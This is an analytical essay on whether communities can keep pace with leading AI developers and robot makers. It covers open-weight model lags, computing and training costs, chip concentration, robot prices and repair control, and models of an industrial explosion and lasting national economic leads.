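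Two governments' evaluations of GLM-5.2 show that a model can be only a few months behind the best closed models and still be much less capable. AISI found it only four months behind on most hacking tasks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Both can be right, as scores on a general index of ability illustrate. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, level with a closed model only 3.4 months older. The best closed model had already reached 60 by then.

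The formula is limited because ability doesn't double on a regular schedule. A 16-fold lead on some measure may also matter very little if the follower can already do the job. Such a lead matters most in the contests Smith describes, where each side has to beat the other.

All the published lags also start from a model's public release, but developers have their models before then. If the leader uses its best model internally for three months before releasing it, a four-month lag is really seven months. With a doubling time of four months, its advantage is then 3.4-fold instead of twofold. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public for safety reasons, and a developer could do the same to keep an advantage. Epoch lists unreleased models as another reason its estimate may be too low.

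### Running a model you have downloaded

A model's weights are a very large file, and they do nothing without computers to run them. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares weights without computing power to DNA in a test tube. The comparison is about AI systems that might copy themselves to escape control, but the same limit applies to a town that downloads a model and has nothing to run it on.

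One version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 has 397 billion parameters. It uses only 17 billion of them for each fragment of text, which reduces the calculation needed, but the computer still has to hold all 397 billion in fast memory. At one byte each, that is 397 gigabytes. A top gaming graphics card has about 32 gigabytes, so a household would need 13 of them. Storing each parameter in half a byte cuts the number of cards to seven but usually reduces quality somewhat.

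A town would more likely buy a server with eight data-centre chips. Eight of Nvidia's H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves room for the model to handle many requests at once. A cooperative or a small hospital could power such a server, which draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, roughly as much electricity as eight American homes use.

Many useful models need far less computing power. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, for example, turns speech into text in 40 languages on a single chip, so a bank or a council can transcribe its recordings without sending them off-site.

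The difference in quantity is much harder to overcome than the difference in quality. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using as much computing power as more than 200,000 of those eight-chip servers. Most of this goes to training and to serving customers. But if OpenAI used 1% of it for a single purpose, it could run over 2,000 times as much AI as a town with one server, even if both used the same model. That matters little for planning road repairs, but a great deal in a dispute where one side can search a million documents overnight and the other needs years.

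A community can rent extra computing power when it needs it, and for most purposes that is the sensible choice. Renting makes the community dependent on a cloud company, but it is in a stronger position if it can move an open-weight model to another supplier than if it uses a model only the developer can run.

### Training without a data centre

Communities could try to train models together in case the companies that publish weights stop doing so, but their internet connections would be an obstacle. In a data centre, thousands of chips share results over very fast connections after every step of training. A model with 72 billion parameters takes up about 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which would take more than three hours to send over a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection. Training can involve hundreds of thousands of steps, so sending this much data after each one is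 impractical.

Decentralised training gets around this by exchanging much less data, much less often:

1. Every participant starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each trains its own copy on a different share of the text for, say, 500 steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each works out how its parameters have changed, keeps only the largest changes and rounds them off. This compression might shrink the file a hundredfold.
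4. The participants exchange these files and average the changes. Everyone applies the average to the starting copy, and the next round begins.

With those figures, each exchange takes about two minutes instead of three hours, and it happens once every 500 steps.

These savings have drawbacks. The copies drift apart between exchanges, and if they drift too far, averaging improves the model less. A careless or hostile participant can send in bad changes, so the network has to check what it receives. Training also needs several times as much memory as running a model, typically more than a terabyte for one with 72 billion parameters, so participants in this kind of run need powerful servers. To include gaming computers, a network has to divide the model itself among them, and the machines then have to exchange intermediate results constantly.

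One network trained a 72-billion-parameter model in early 2026, which shows that the method works at a respectable size, but frontier training is far larger. By a standard approximation, training takes six calculations per parameter for every fragment of text, so a 72-billion-parameter model needs about 4.3 × 10^23 calculations per trillion fragments. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 calculations and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10^25. The network would have to train its model on about 13 trillion fragments to use as much computing as Kimi K2.5, and about 150 trillion to use as much as GPT-5. A speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is 5 × 10^26 calculations, more than seven times the figure for GPT-5.

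Networks of volunteers could plausibly reach the scale of a good open-weight model within a few years, especially if training keeps getting cheaper. Reaching the frontier would take far more hardware than they have gathered so far, and frontier developers are still adding to theirs. For communities, decentralised training is realistically useful as insurance in case companies stop publishing models. It could then keep communities from falling ever further behind the frontier.

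### Chips have not spread

Chip production is much more concentrated than the market for AI models, with TSMC alone doing most of the advanced manufacturing and packaging. Anyone can copy a model in an afternoon, but an advanced chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars, takes years to build, and needs lithography machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, can make.

Goldstein and Salib leave chips, chip factories and cloud computing out of their analysis, so their conclusion about models doesn't extend to these. They mention that Google's own AI chips have challenged Nvidia. But Google, like Nvidia, relies on TSMC to manufacture its chips, so more competition in design has done little to spread production. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that parts of the AI supply chain are monopolies or oligopolies,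 and this is clearly true of chips.

Fast following also makes less economic sense in chipmaking than in AI model development. Late developers of AI models benefit from falling costs and other people's published research, while a late chipmaker has to master a physical process that the leader has refined over decades. By the time its factory opens, the leader has usually moved on to a newer generation.

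The largest AI developers depend on the same factories, and this shared dependence gives the factories' host countries some bargaining power. But in a shortage, suppliers will usually serve a buyer that orders a million chips before a town that orders eight.

### What would settle the question

The evidence suggests that, for now, only a few developers have the newest AI and the ability to run it in enormous quantities. AI at roughly last year's level is spreading widely, and a community with modest hardware can keep it for good.

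It should already be possible to test directly whether this will continue. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in hacking, one of them should have matched the April 2026 jumps by some point between August and November. In October, Epoch estimated that GLM-5.3 was level with the frontier of about March or April, which is too close to the jumps to show whether it has matched them. AISI could find out by running its private tasks on the newest open-weight models. A clear match would suggest that even large leads don't last. If open-weight models still fall well short next spring, the lag has grown.

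Testers should publish both the doubling time and the lag, because either figure alone can be misleading. They would also need scores for the developers' best internal models, which only the developers or a government can provide.

Whether Smith is right about profits depends on which models customers buy. If most companies switch to six-month-old models once these are cheap, the leaders' margins will fall and rivals will find it easier to catch up. If companies instead keep paying many times as much for the newest model, the leaders will have the money to pull further ahead. And if Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all close their next models, communities will find out how much their independence in AI depended on those three companies publishing their models.

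## Can communities own, run and repair the robots they need?

Even if developers keep publishing good models, communities will also need machines for physical work, which they cannot download. Some robots already sell at prices a cooperative could afford. But the cheapest ones do very little, and their owners often have less control over them than over a downloaded model.

### Prices and makers

Most robots in factories are industrial arms that repeat a programmed movement. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. The federation values a record year's installations at $16.7 billion, or roughly $30,000 per robot. These arms suit repetitive work, such as packing the same box all day in a bakery, but they can't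 do jobs like mending a roof.

Many companies build general-purpose robots as humanoids. The Chinese maker Unitree lists its 1.2-metre R1 from $4,900 before tax and shipping, and the stronger G1 from $13,500. Buyers who don't need legs can get two arms on a fixed or mobile base from $3,930, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree releases dual-arm humanoid robot starting at $3,930* (2026). Unitree's adult-height H2 costs $29,900, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). The American company 1X sells its NEO home robot for $20,000 or rents it out for $499 a month, according to *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025).

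Chinese companies shipped 97% of the world's humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026). In 2025, the Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree each shipped over 5,000, while the American companies Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred at most (Fortune, 2026). A dissatisfied customer can change supplier, since China has more than 140 humanoid makers (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). But the Chinese government could stop almost all of these makers from exporting.

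Analysts disagree about what buyers use these robots for. Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates that over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and training-data collection, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. Smart Analytics Global, the firm behind WAM's figures, attributes more than 70% to industrial and commercial uses. One firm could count a robot that greets visitors at a theme park as entertainment and the other could count it as commercial, which may explain much of the gap. Counterpoint's categories are more useful for judging whether robots can support a town, because they separate factory and warehouse work from other uses. By its figures, only about 4,000 humanoids went to that work in those six months.

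Counterpoint later counted more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026. Most of the recent growth was in parks, shops and other public places. Factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

### What the robots can do

When The Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO in October 2025, the robot completed no tasks by itself because a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it throughout, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. Even with human control, NEO was slow. *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, from smartmania.cz, describes an early press test in which it took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

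Those tests are now over a year old, and 1X's chief executive has promised that NEO will do most tasks without human control by the end of 2026, though not very well at first. But in September 2026, most humanoids still did specialised jobs and often needed teleoperation (remote control by a person), according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*.

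Robots do much better at repetitive work than at long, varied tasks. Figure says its robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina during 2025, with a target of placing over 99% of them correctly. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest with 50 long household tasks in simulated homes, the winning system scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. Newer systems have probably improved on that, but a simulated home is easier for a robot than a real one with wet floors and worn machinery.

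Long jobs are difficult partly because small failure rates add up. If a robot completes each step with probability s, it completes a job of k steps without help with probability

s^k

A robot that completes each step correctly 95% of the time will finish a 20-step job 36% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to 82%, and at 99.9%, to 98%. These figures assume that steps fail independently and that the robot never corrects a mistake, so they understate the success rate of a robot that can notice a dropped plate and pick it up. They still explain how a robot that looks impressive in a short video can be exhausting to supervise for a day.

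### Which parts a community could make

Most of the difficulty in building a robot lies in its joints. Each powered joint has an actuator, which turns electricity into movement:

1. The battery sends current through copper coils in a motor.
2. The coils' magnetic field pushes against permanent magnets, so the motor spins quickly but with little force.
3. A gearbox slows the rotation and multiplies the torque, or turning force.
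4. A sensor called an encoder measures the joint's angle, and a small circuit keeps adjusting the current to correct errors.

Holding a 5-kilogram bag of potatoes 60 centimetres from the shoulder takes 5 × 9.8 × 0.6, or about 29 newton-metres of torque, not counting the weight of the arm. A 1-newton-metre motor can supply this through a 40-to-1 gearbox if the gears lose no more than about a quarter of the torque.

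The gears also have to fit together very precisely. If the shoulder has half a degree of play, a hand 60 centimetres away can move by about 5 millimetres. That is accurate enough for carrying sacks but not for fitting a screw.

The table gives a rough idea of who could make or repair each part.

| Part | A town workshop | A region of several million people | Main sources today |
|---|---|---|---|
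| Frame and covers | Can make them | Can make them | Many countries |
| Motors | Can replace them and sometimes rewind them | Can make them with imported magnets | China and other industrial countries |
| Gearboxes | Can fit new ones and print plastic ones for light work | Can make them with good machine tools and practice | Specialists, mainly in Japan and China |
| Rare-earth magnets | Can only reuse them | Would need imported material and a specialised plant | Mostly China |
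| Batteries | Can assemble packs from cells | Could build a cell factory but would import materials | Mostly China |
| Cameras and other sensors | Can replace them | Can assemble them from imported chips | A few chipmakers, mostly in Asia |
| Computer | Can replace it | Can assemble boards from imported chips | A few advanced chip factories |

A region with skilled engineers could probably build much of a robot. 1X (2026) says that its California factory, with just over 200 staff and about 5,400 square metres of space, makes its own motors, transmissions, batteries and sensors. It also says the factory has the capacity to build 10,000 robots a year, though actual output may be lower. 1X may still buy the battery cells from other companies, and the robot's computer comes from Nvidia. Unitree also makes its own motors, gear reducers and sensors, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026).

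Rare-earth magnets are harder to replace. China makes around 90% of the strongest kind. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for some of them, and Elon Musk said this was affecting production of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. Makers can use ferrite magnets, which are mostly iron oxide, but these are only about a third as strong, so the motors have to be bigger and heavier.

Extra weight matters less in a robot on wheels, which doesn't have to balance. It also has fewer joints to maintain. Twelve of the 26 joints in the standard R1 are in its legs, so a town with reasonably flat paths could avoid nearly half of them by buying only the upper body and mounting it on wheels.

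### Open designs

Some engineers publish robot designs that anyone can build. The parts for Berkeley Humanoid Lite, a robot from the University of California, Berkeley, cost less than $5,000. The builder prints the body and gearboxes on an ordinary 3D printer, then orders motors, motor controllers, a battery, a motion sensor and a small computer online. The gearboxes spread the load over many teeth, which helps the plastic gears last. But the robot is only about 80 centimetres tall, and plastic gears bend and wear more than steel ones.

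LeRobot, a free software library from Hugging Face, supports cheap open-source arms such as the SO-101. One arm needs six hobby motors, a control board, a power supply and printed parts, which together cost a little over $100. The owner teaches it by moving a second arm by hand while the first one copies. After recording perhaps 50 repetitions, the owner trains a model to reproduce the movement. A community can therefore teach the robot a local job without the maker's help. But the SO-101 can lift only light objects, so a farm would get more use from the training method than from this arm.

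Hugging Face also sells Reachy Mini, an open-source desktop robot that launched in 2025 at $299, or $449 with its own computer and battery. It has a moving head but no hands, so it is for learning and conversation.

People could train on these designs before repairing bigger machines. The designs remove the need for a maker's permission, but an owner who knows which motor has failed still has to buy a replacement.

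### Owning a robot without controlling it

Unitree updates its R1 robot remotely, and owners can program only the educational version. A programmable version of Unitree's G1 can cost far more than the basic one. MIT recorded a quote of $60,000 for a programmable G1 in December 2025. Part of the difference pays for better hands and other equipment rather than the ability to program the robot.

NEO's owners depend on 1X for software updates that add new abilities, and they can book a company employee to guide the robot through chores it doesn't know. But 1X says the robot's onboard computer can make decisions without relying heavily on distant servers, and smartmania.cz reports that owners can guide the robot themselves with a headset. A town could therefore provide its own operators, as long as 1X's app kept working.

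People who rent robots have less protection. Rental is already the dominant business model for transport and logistics robots in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Renters avoid repair bills, but they have no robot when the contract ends.

Several cases show what can happen when a company keeps control of a machine it has sold:

- In 2022, Russian troops took about $5 million worth of farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine. By the time some of it reached Chechnya, someone had locked it remotely. The lock worked against thieves, but the same mechanism could work against an owner whom the maker's government wanted to punish.
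- In December 2024, Embodied, which made a $799 children's robot called Moxie, ran out of money and warned that the robots would stop working when its servers closed. It later released software that let owners run Moxie from their own computers.
- Polish trains made by Newag stopped working after an independent workshop had serviced them. Security researchers whom the workshop hired said they found code that disabled trains left at competitors' repair yards. Newag denied putting it there.

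Farmers have complained about repair restrictions for years. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission and two states sued Deere, alleging that farmers pay more and wait longer for some repairs because Deere gives the necessary software only to its dealers. Deere disputes this.

Repair law helps some owners. Since 2024, Colorado has required manufacturers to give farmers the parts, manuals and software they need for repairs. American copyright rules let owners bypass software locks to repair tractors, but don't allow companies to sell tools for doing it. Since July 2026, the European Union has required makers of certain products, including phones and washing machines, to offer repairs after the guarantee ends. General-purpose robots are not among them. A law written for tractors might cover a robot that only works in fields, but it is less clear whether it would cover one that also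 cooks.

A community can ask for stronger terms when it buys robots, such as software that runs offline, the means to install the community's own software, full repair manuals and several years' supply of parts. An order for 2,000 humanoids would equal about 5% of all those shipped in the first nine months of 2026, so a single town could be a major customer. It may have less leverage later, as Fortune reports a forecast of over a million robots a year by the early 2030s, when the same order would be at most 0.2% of annual sales.

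### An illustrative town of 10,000

Suppose a town of 10,000 people buys one robot for every five residents, at $20,000 each. The 2,000 robots cost $40 million. If they last five years, each resident pays $800 a year. The next table shows the same calculation with current prices, leaving out tax, shipping and repairs.

| Robot | Price | Cost for 2,000 | Per resident per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree R1, basic | $4,900 | $9.8 million | $196 |
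| Unitree G1, basic | $13,500 | $27 million | $540 |
| 1X NEO, bought | $20,000 | $40 million | $800 |
| 1X NEO, rented | $499 a month | $12 million a year | $1,198 |
| Unitree H2 | $29,900 | $59.8 million | $1,196 |
| Unitree G1, programmable | $60,000 (one quote) | $120 million | $2,400 |

The R1 is the cheapest option, but its price is misleading because the robot runs for about an hour on a charge, its arms can carry only about 2 kilograms, and the basic model has a six-month warranty. The five-year lifespan is an assumption, because nobody has run a large fleet of humanoids for that long. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that examined the G1's parts, says that Unitree's humanoids have a reputation for imperfect reliability.

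Repairs can change the result considerably. If P is the price of a robot, n the number of people who share it, L its life in years and m yearly upkeep as a fraction of the price, each resident pays

(P/n) × (1/L + m)

With upkeep at 10% of the price, the $20,000 robot costs each resident $1,200 a year. If it lasts only two years, the cost doubles to $2,400.

Upkeep also affects whether a town can refuse a bad offer. In the earlier mining town example, each household needed $600 a month and would have $700 without the mine, of which $500 was the value of its robots' work. A household of two and a half people has half a robot, which costs about $83 a month to maintain. That leaves $617, which is just enough, but the household would also need to save $167 a month towards a replacement, leaving only $450. The town could refuse the mining company while its robots lasted, but it would need other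 income to replace them.

The robots would also have to be good enough to earn that $500. At $15 an hour, each robot would have to do useful work that would take a person about 67 hours a month. The robot could work more slowly than a person, since it can work at night, but the town should subtract the time people spend controlling and repairing it from the hours it saves.

Electricity would be a small problem by comparison. NEO has a 0.75-kilowatt-hour battery that lasts about four hours. If every robot used four full charges a day, the fleet would need about 6,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly what 200 American homes use in a day.

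### If imports stopped

Even with its own robots, the town would still have to import:

- motors, bearings, precision gearboxes and magnets
- battery cells, cameras and computer chips
- machine tools, copper wire, printer plastic and lubricants
- new AI models and fixes for security flaws
- goods the robots can't make, such as medicines, solar panels and most fertiliser.

Software could fail before the hardware does. A robot that has to contact its maker's server regularly might stop within days of losing contact. If the town had insisted on software that works offline, its robots would keep working until parts wore out.

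Batteries would probably be the next problem. Many lithium-ion batteries lose about a fifth of their capacity after 1,000 full charges, and a robot that uses four charges a day reaches that point in 250 days. It would still work, but for less time on each charge. A town could stockpile cells, provided the robot accepts packs the town assembles itself.

If the robots lasted five years and their ages were evenly spread, the town would lose 400 a year, or half the fleet in two and a half years. Repairers could slow this by taking parts from broken robots. The robot maker Figure found at BMW that the forearm failed more often than any other part. If left and right forearms were interchangeable, repairers could make one working robot from two that each had a broken forearm. If they could do this with every failure, the town would lose 200 robots a year and still have half its fleet after five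 years.

Cubans kept American cars from the 1950s running for decades under the US embargo by fitting Soviet engines and home-made parts. But those cars had no software that a manufacturer could lock, and Cuba could import supplies from the Soviet Union for much of that time. A town that relies on robots might keep them doing essential work for several years if it had a good stock of spares.

### Making robots locally or buying them

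Large factories have a considerable cost advantage. SemiAnalysis estimates that Unitree earns a 67% gross margin on the G1 at a price of $27,300, which implies that each one costs about $9,000 to make. A local workshop would struggle to match that even if it made no profit.

Manufacturing costs often fall by a steady percentage each time a maker's total output doubles. Suppose they fall by 15%. A company that has built a million robots has doubled its output about 6.6 more times than a region that has built 10,000. Its costs are therefore

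0.85^6.6 ≈ 0.34

times the region's. If the large company's robot costs $20,000, the region's costs nearly $60,000, and the town's bill rises from $800 to about $2,300 per resident a year. The 15% is an assumption, and the gap would be smaller if the region bought the same mass-produced motors and battery cells as everyone else.

A town would therefore usually do better to buy robots and learn to repair them than to build them from scratch. A region could make frames, battery packs and perhaps gearboxes, keep a large stock of magnets and computers, and pay somewhat more for robots whose parts are interchangeable between makers. The extra cost is worth it if it prevents one supplier from stopping the whole fleet.

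A convincing test of local self-provision would run for at least a year in a real town. Robots would grow food, repair buildings and maintain the energy supply without any contact with their makers, and would be repaired locally using only parts already in stock. Researchers would count the human hours saved, minus the time spent operating and repairing the robots, and record how many robots still worked at the end. They would also give a similar town the same amount of money for tractors, ordinary tools and wages. The case for robots would be strong if the town with robots needed less outside income than the other town, produced at least as much and still had most of its robots working.

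As a much cheaper first trial, a cooperative could disconnect 20 robots from the internet for a month, have its own mechanics deal with every fault, and count how many robots still worked at the end.

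## Could the leader in automated production outgrow everyone else?

A town that keeps its robots running can still fall far behind an industry whose robots build more robots. An industry can now expand only as fast as it finds workers. If robots could do all the work of making robots, factories would produce their own workforce, and each batch of robots would help build the next. Today's robots are nowhere near able to do this, so all estimates of how fast such an industry would grow are about machines that don't exist yet.

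### Robots that build robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call this loop an industrial explosion. In *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they describe as a rough research note, they expect it to start after AI has automated most mental work, and to go more slowly than that automation. A developer can run millions of copies of a new model almost at once, but a company with a perfect robot design would still need years to build millions of robots. They divide the industrial explosion into three stages.

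In the first, AI directs human workers. A builder might carry a phone that lets AI watch the job and suggest the next step, while other AI systems plan the whole site. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold, and they get the number by multiplying three factors:

- 2, because ordinary workers would come closer to the best ones, who produce 1.5 to 2 times the average in studies within firms
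- 3, because ordinary firms would come closer to the best-run firms, which are about three times as productive as the average
- 2, because office workers who had lost their jobs to AI would move to manual work.

The product is 12, which they round to 10. Even 10 looks high. The best firms are productive partly because they have the best workers and machines, so multiplying the first two factors counts some of the same advantage twice. Doubling the number of builders also doesn't double what they build if they have to share the same cranes.

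In the second stage, robots replace the workers, so the natural measure of speed is how long the stock of robots takes to double. The world's stock most recently doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that a fully automated industry, using today's machinery but with plenty of AI to run it, would initially double its robots in about a year.

One of their two methods compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturing added value equal to about 48% of the value of its buildings and equipment, so investing all of that in new factories would have doubled the stock in about two years. The calculation leaves out the cost of labour, but they expect running factories day and night to make up for it. They also expect better management by AI to cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

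The other method works out how soon a humanoid robot would pay for its own construction:

1. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year.
2. A robot could work three times as many hours and, with AI directing it, might get twice as much done in each. Its work would be worth $240,000 a year.
3. If the robot costs $100,000, it earns that back in five months.
4. Doubling the number of robots also means building new factories, which now takes one to two years, and rushing would be very expensive. This raises the doubling time to between one and two years.
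5. AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay may account for half of a robot's cost, which brings the doubling time back to about a year or less.

Both methods assume robots that can already do everything a manual worker can, and several of the adjustments are guesses. Three or four years would fit the evidence just as well, and Davidson and Hadshar write "a few years" at one point. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years, but those industries could hire workers and buy machines from the rest of the economy.

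Growth would speed up if robots became cheaper as makers gained experience. In the economy as a whole, costs halve after production doubles about three times, and Davidson and Hadshar expect robot costs to halve after one to five doublings. When a robot costs half as much, the same effort builds twice as many, so the number of robots doubles in half the time.

Suppose the doubling time starts at a year and halves after every three doublings. The industry is 8 times its original size after three years, 64 times after four and a half, and 512 times after five and a quarter. Each set of three doublings takes half as long as the one before, so the formula gives infinite output after six years. It would take ten years if the doubling time halved after every five doublings, and two years if it halved after every one. Physical limits would stop the growth before then, but the timing depends heavily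 on the learning rate, which nobody has measured properly for robots.

The third stage consists of very small machines that build things almost atom by atom. Small things can reproduce faster than large ones. In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time. The comparison is limited because flies and rats don't build chip factories, and nobody knows how to make tiny machines that could. The second stage is therefore a much better basis for planning.

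### An estimate from American industry data

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure from much more detailed data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). The paper uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. For example, they show how much aluminium aircraft makers use and how much electricity smelters use to make aluminium. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

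Binder assumed that robots and computer chips do all the work, so the economy has to make those too. He used a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the necessary industries could grow together without running short of one another's products. If all output went into expansion, the economy would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If half went to people instead, it would double every 20 months. Even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would make little difference, because they are a small part of the total.

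The American economy grows far more slowly than this today because extra factories would have no workers. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

The two estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their first method, and both estimates use American government data. Binder's estimate is better because it includes the mines, power stations and construction firms that factories depend on. But it gives the maximum growth rate of an economy that already consists mostly of machines for making machines.

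The transition would take longer. In Binder's model, total production takes several years to double. Electricity output doubles in about four years, then again in another two. Investors would meanwhile outbid everyone else for machinery and builders, so physical goods would become more expensive at first. A town that put off buying robots until then, hoping for lower prices, could end up paying more.

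Some jobs might be hard to automate, but Binder thinks this would matter less than people expect. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone could move to those tasks, and output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. He assumes people could learn the remaining tasks and would agree to do them.

### When a lead grows by itself

A leader can outgrow everyone else only if it grows at a faster rate than they do. If two economies both double every year, the one that starts twice as large stays twice as large. Binder points out that a country two years ahead would produce four times as much as its rival, and that this ratio would stay the same as long as both kept doubling every year.

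A lead widens when growth accelerates with size. Let Y be an economy's output and t the time in years, and suppose that

dY/dt = 0.05·Y²

The growth rate is then 5% multiplied by output, so a leader that starts at 2 grows at 10% a year and a follower that starts at 1 grows at 5%. An economy that starts at Y₀ reaches

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − 0.05·Y₀·t)

This assumes that each economy grows using only its own resources, but in practice the follower can copy the leader's technology. The last two columns of the table show the leader's size relative to the follower's if copying closes half or all of the gap between their growth rates.

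| Year | Leader | Follower, no copying | Ratio, no copying | Ratio, half copying | Ratio, full copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 8 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 9.5 | 40 | 1.9 | 21 | 5.5 | 2 |

If the follower copies nothing from the leader, the leader is 21 times as large as the follower after nine and a half years, even though the follower has nearly doubled its output. If the follower copies everything, the leader never gets further ahead. A follower that copies well can even catch up, as Japan and South Korea did in the twentieth century by adopting technology that others had developed.

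The equation is also at the fast end of what Davidson and Hadshar expect, because the growth rate doubles every time output does. If output had to double three times for the growth rate to double, the leader would have to grow 310-fold to get 21 times ahead, rather than 20-fold as in the table.

### Could one country leave the rest behind?

Davidson applies this reasoning to whole countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). A country that came to produce nearly everything might gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. He sets aside whether other countries would use force to prevent it.

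Trade is the first obstacle. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States might pass half alone if AI raised its relative size as much as the industrial revolution raised Britain's, which would give it about 70%. Together with its allies, it already has more than half.

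Every country relies on imports, especially for advanced chips. In one of Davidson's examples, a sudden end to trade cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, so a government determined to dominate might accept the loss.

Davidson is much more worried about copying. Rivals can take apart a robot they have bought, or train their AI on the answers of a model they pay to use. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are also outside the United States. American AI companies would earn a great deal by telling workers in German factories, for example, how to build better robots, but those robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid some of its companies' most profitable sales.

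He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this is most likely to happen if a US-led bloc extends its chip export controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try.

One critic replied to Davidson that even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the rest of the world, given a long enough lead in AI and no attack or blockade. People copy technology at human speed, the critic argued, so if AI made the leader progress a hundred times faster than normal, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of normal progress. By the time German engineers had understood a product, it would be obsolete. Spying would also get harder, because few humans would know anything worth stealing. Davidson answered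 that the engineers would have powerful AI of their own, and that firms such as ASML, with its monopoly on chipmaking machines, could hold out for a large share of the profits.

Much of this disagreement depends on the robot doubling time. A country six months ahead of an otherwise equal rival on the same growth path produces about 1.4 times as much if industry doubles every year, and 64 times as much if it doubles every month. The critic's scenario needs a doubling time close to a month, while existing estimates for today's machinery are close to a year.

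A single company would need even faster growth. Davidson imagines one with a monopoly on frontier AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, against $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If it had nine months before rivals caught up in AI, its capital would have to double every month to overtake everyone else's. He thinks this is unlikely, but more plausible than he first believed, because the company's AI might be far more capable by the time the nine months began.

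Space could make a temporary lead permanent. If growth were confined to the Earth, the leader would eventually reach physical limits and others would catch up. Space would allow far more growth, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country that produced 90% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system's resources while it was ahead, catching up in technology would no longer help the others much. A discussion on Forethought's podcast covered several advantages of reaching space first, including access to scarce orbital slots and the use of material already in space, which doesn't have to be launched from Earth.

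Poor regions may fall behind even if nobody tries to exclude them. The $20,000 robot in the earlier town example costs about $6,000 a year, including upkeep. Replacing a worker with one would save a lot if the worker earns $40,000 a year, but would lose money if the worker earns $2,000. Low wages therefore delay automation in the places that most need to catch up. Something similar happened after the industrial revolution. By rough estimates, average income in Britain was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today.

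### RAND's model of a lasting lead

Tobias Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses a model to test when an early lead in AGI becomes permanent. The model tracks the gaps between a leading bloc and a following bloc in AI quality, AI adoption, hardware and, in some versions, other capital.

Several of these gaps can widen one another. Better AI gets used more widely, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. On the other side, followers copy the technology and leaders run out of new places to use it. When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start is over, the central part of the model comes down to two equations. Let x be the gap in quality and z the gap in use:

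dx/dt = βz − px

dz/dt = ρx − qz

Here β is how strongly wider use improves the AI, and ρ is how strongly better AI increases its use. The gaps would close by themselves at the rates p and q. The lead keeps growing if

βρ > pq

For example, suppose both gaps would shrink by 20% a year on their own, so pq is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If both are 0.3, the product is 0.09 and the leader pulls away. A lasting lead therefore doesn't require AI that improves itself. A hardware shortage doesn't necessarily help the follower either, because a richer leader can buy up new capacity faster.

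Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with randomly chosen values and head starts of 3 to 24 months. In about half of them, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower. In another 28% the gap was set to widen, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. In the remaining 21% conditions favoured the follower catching up.

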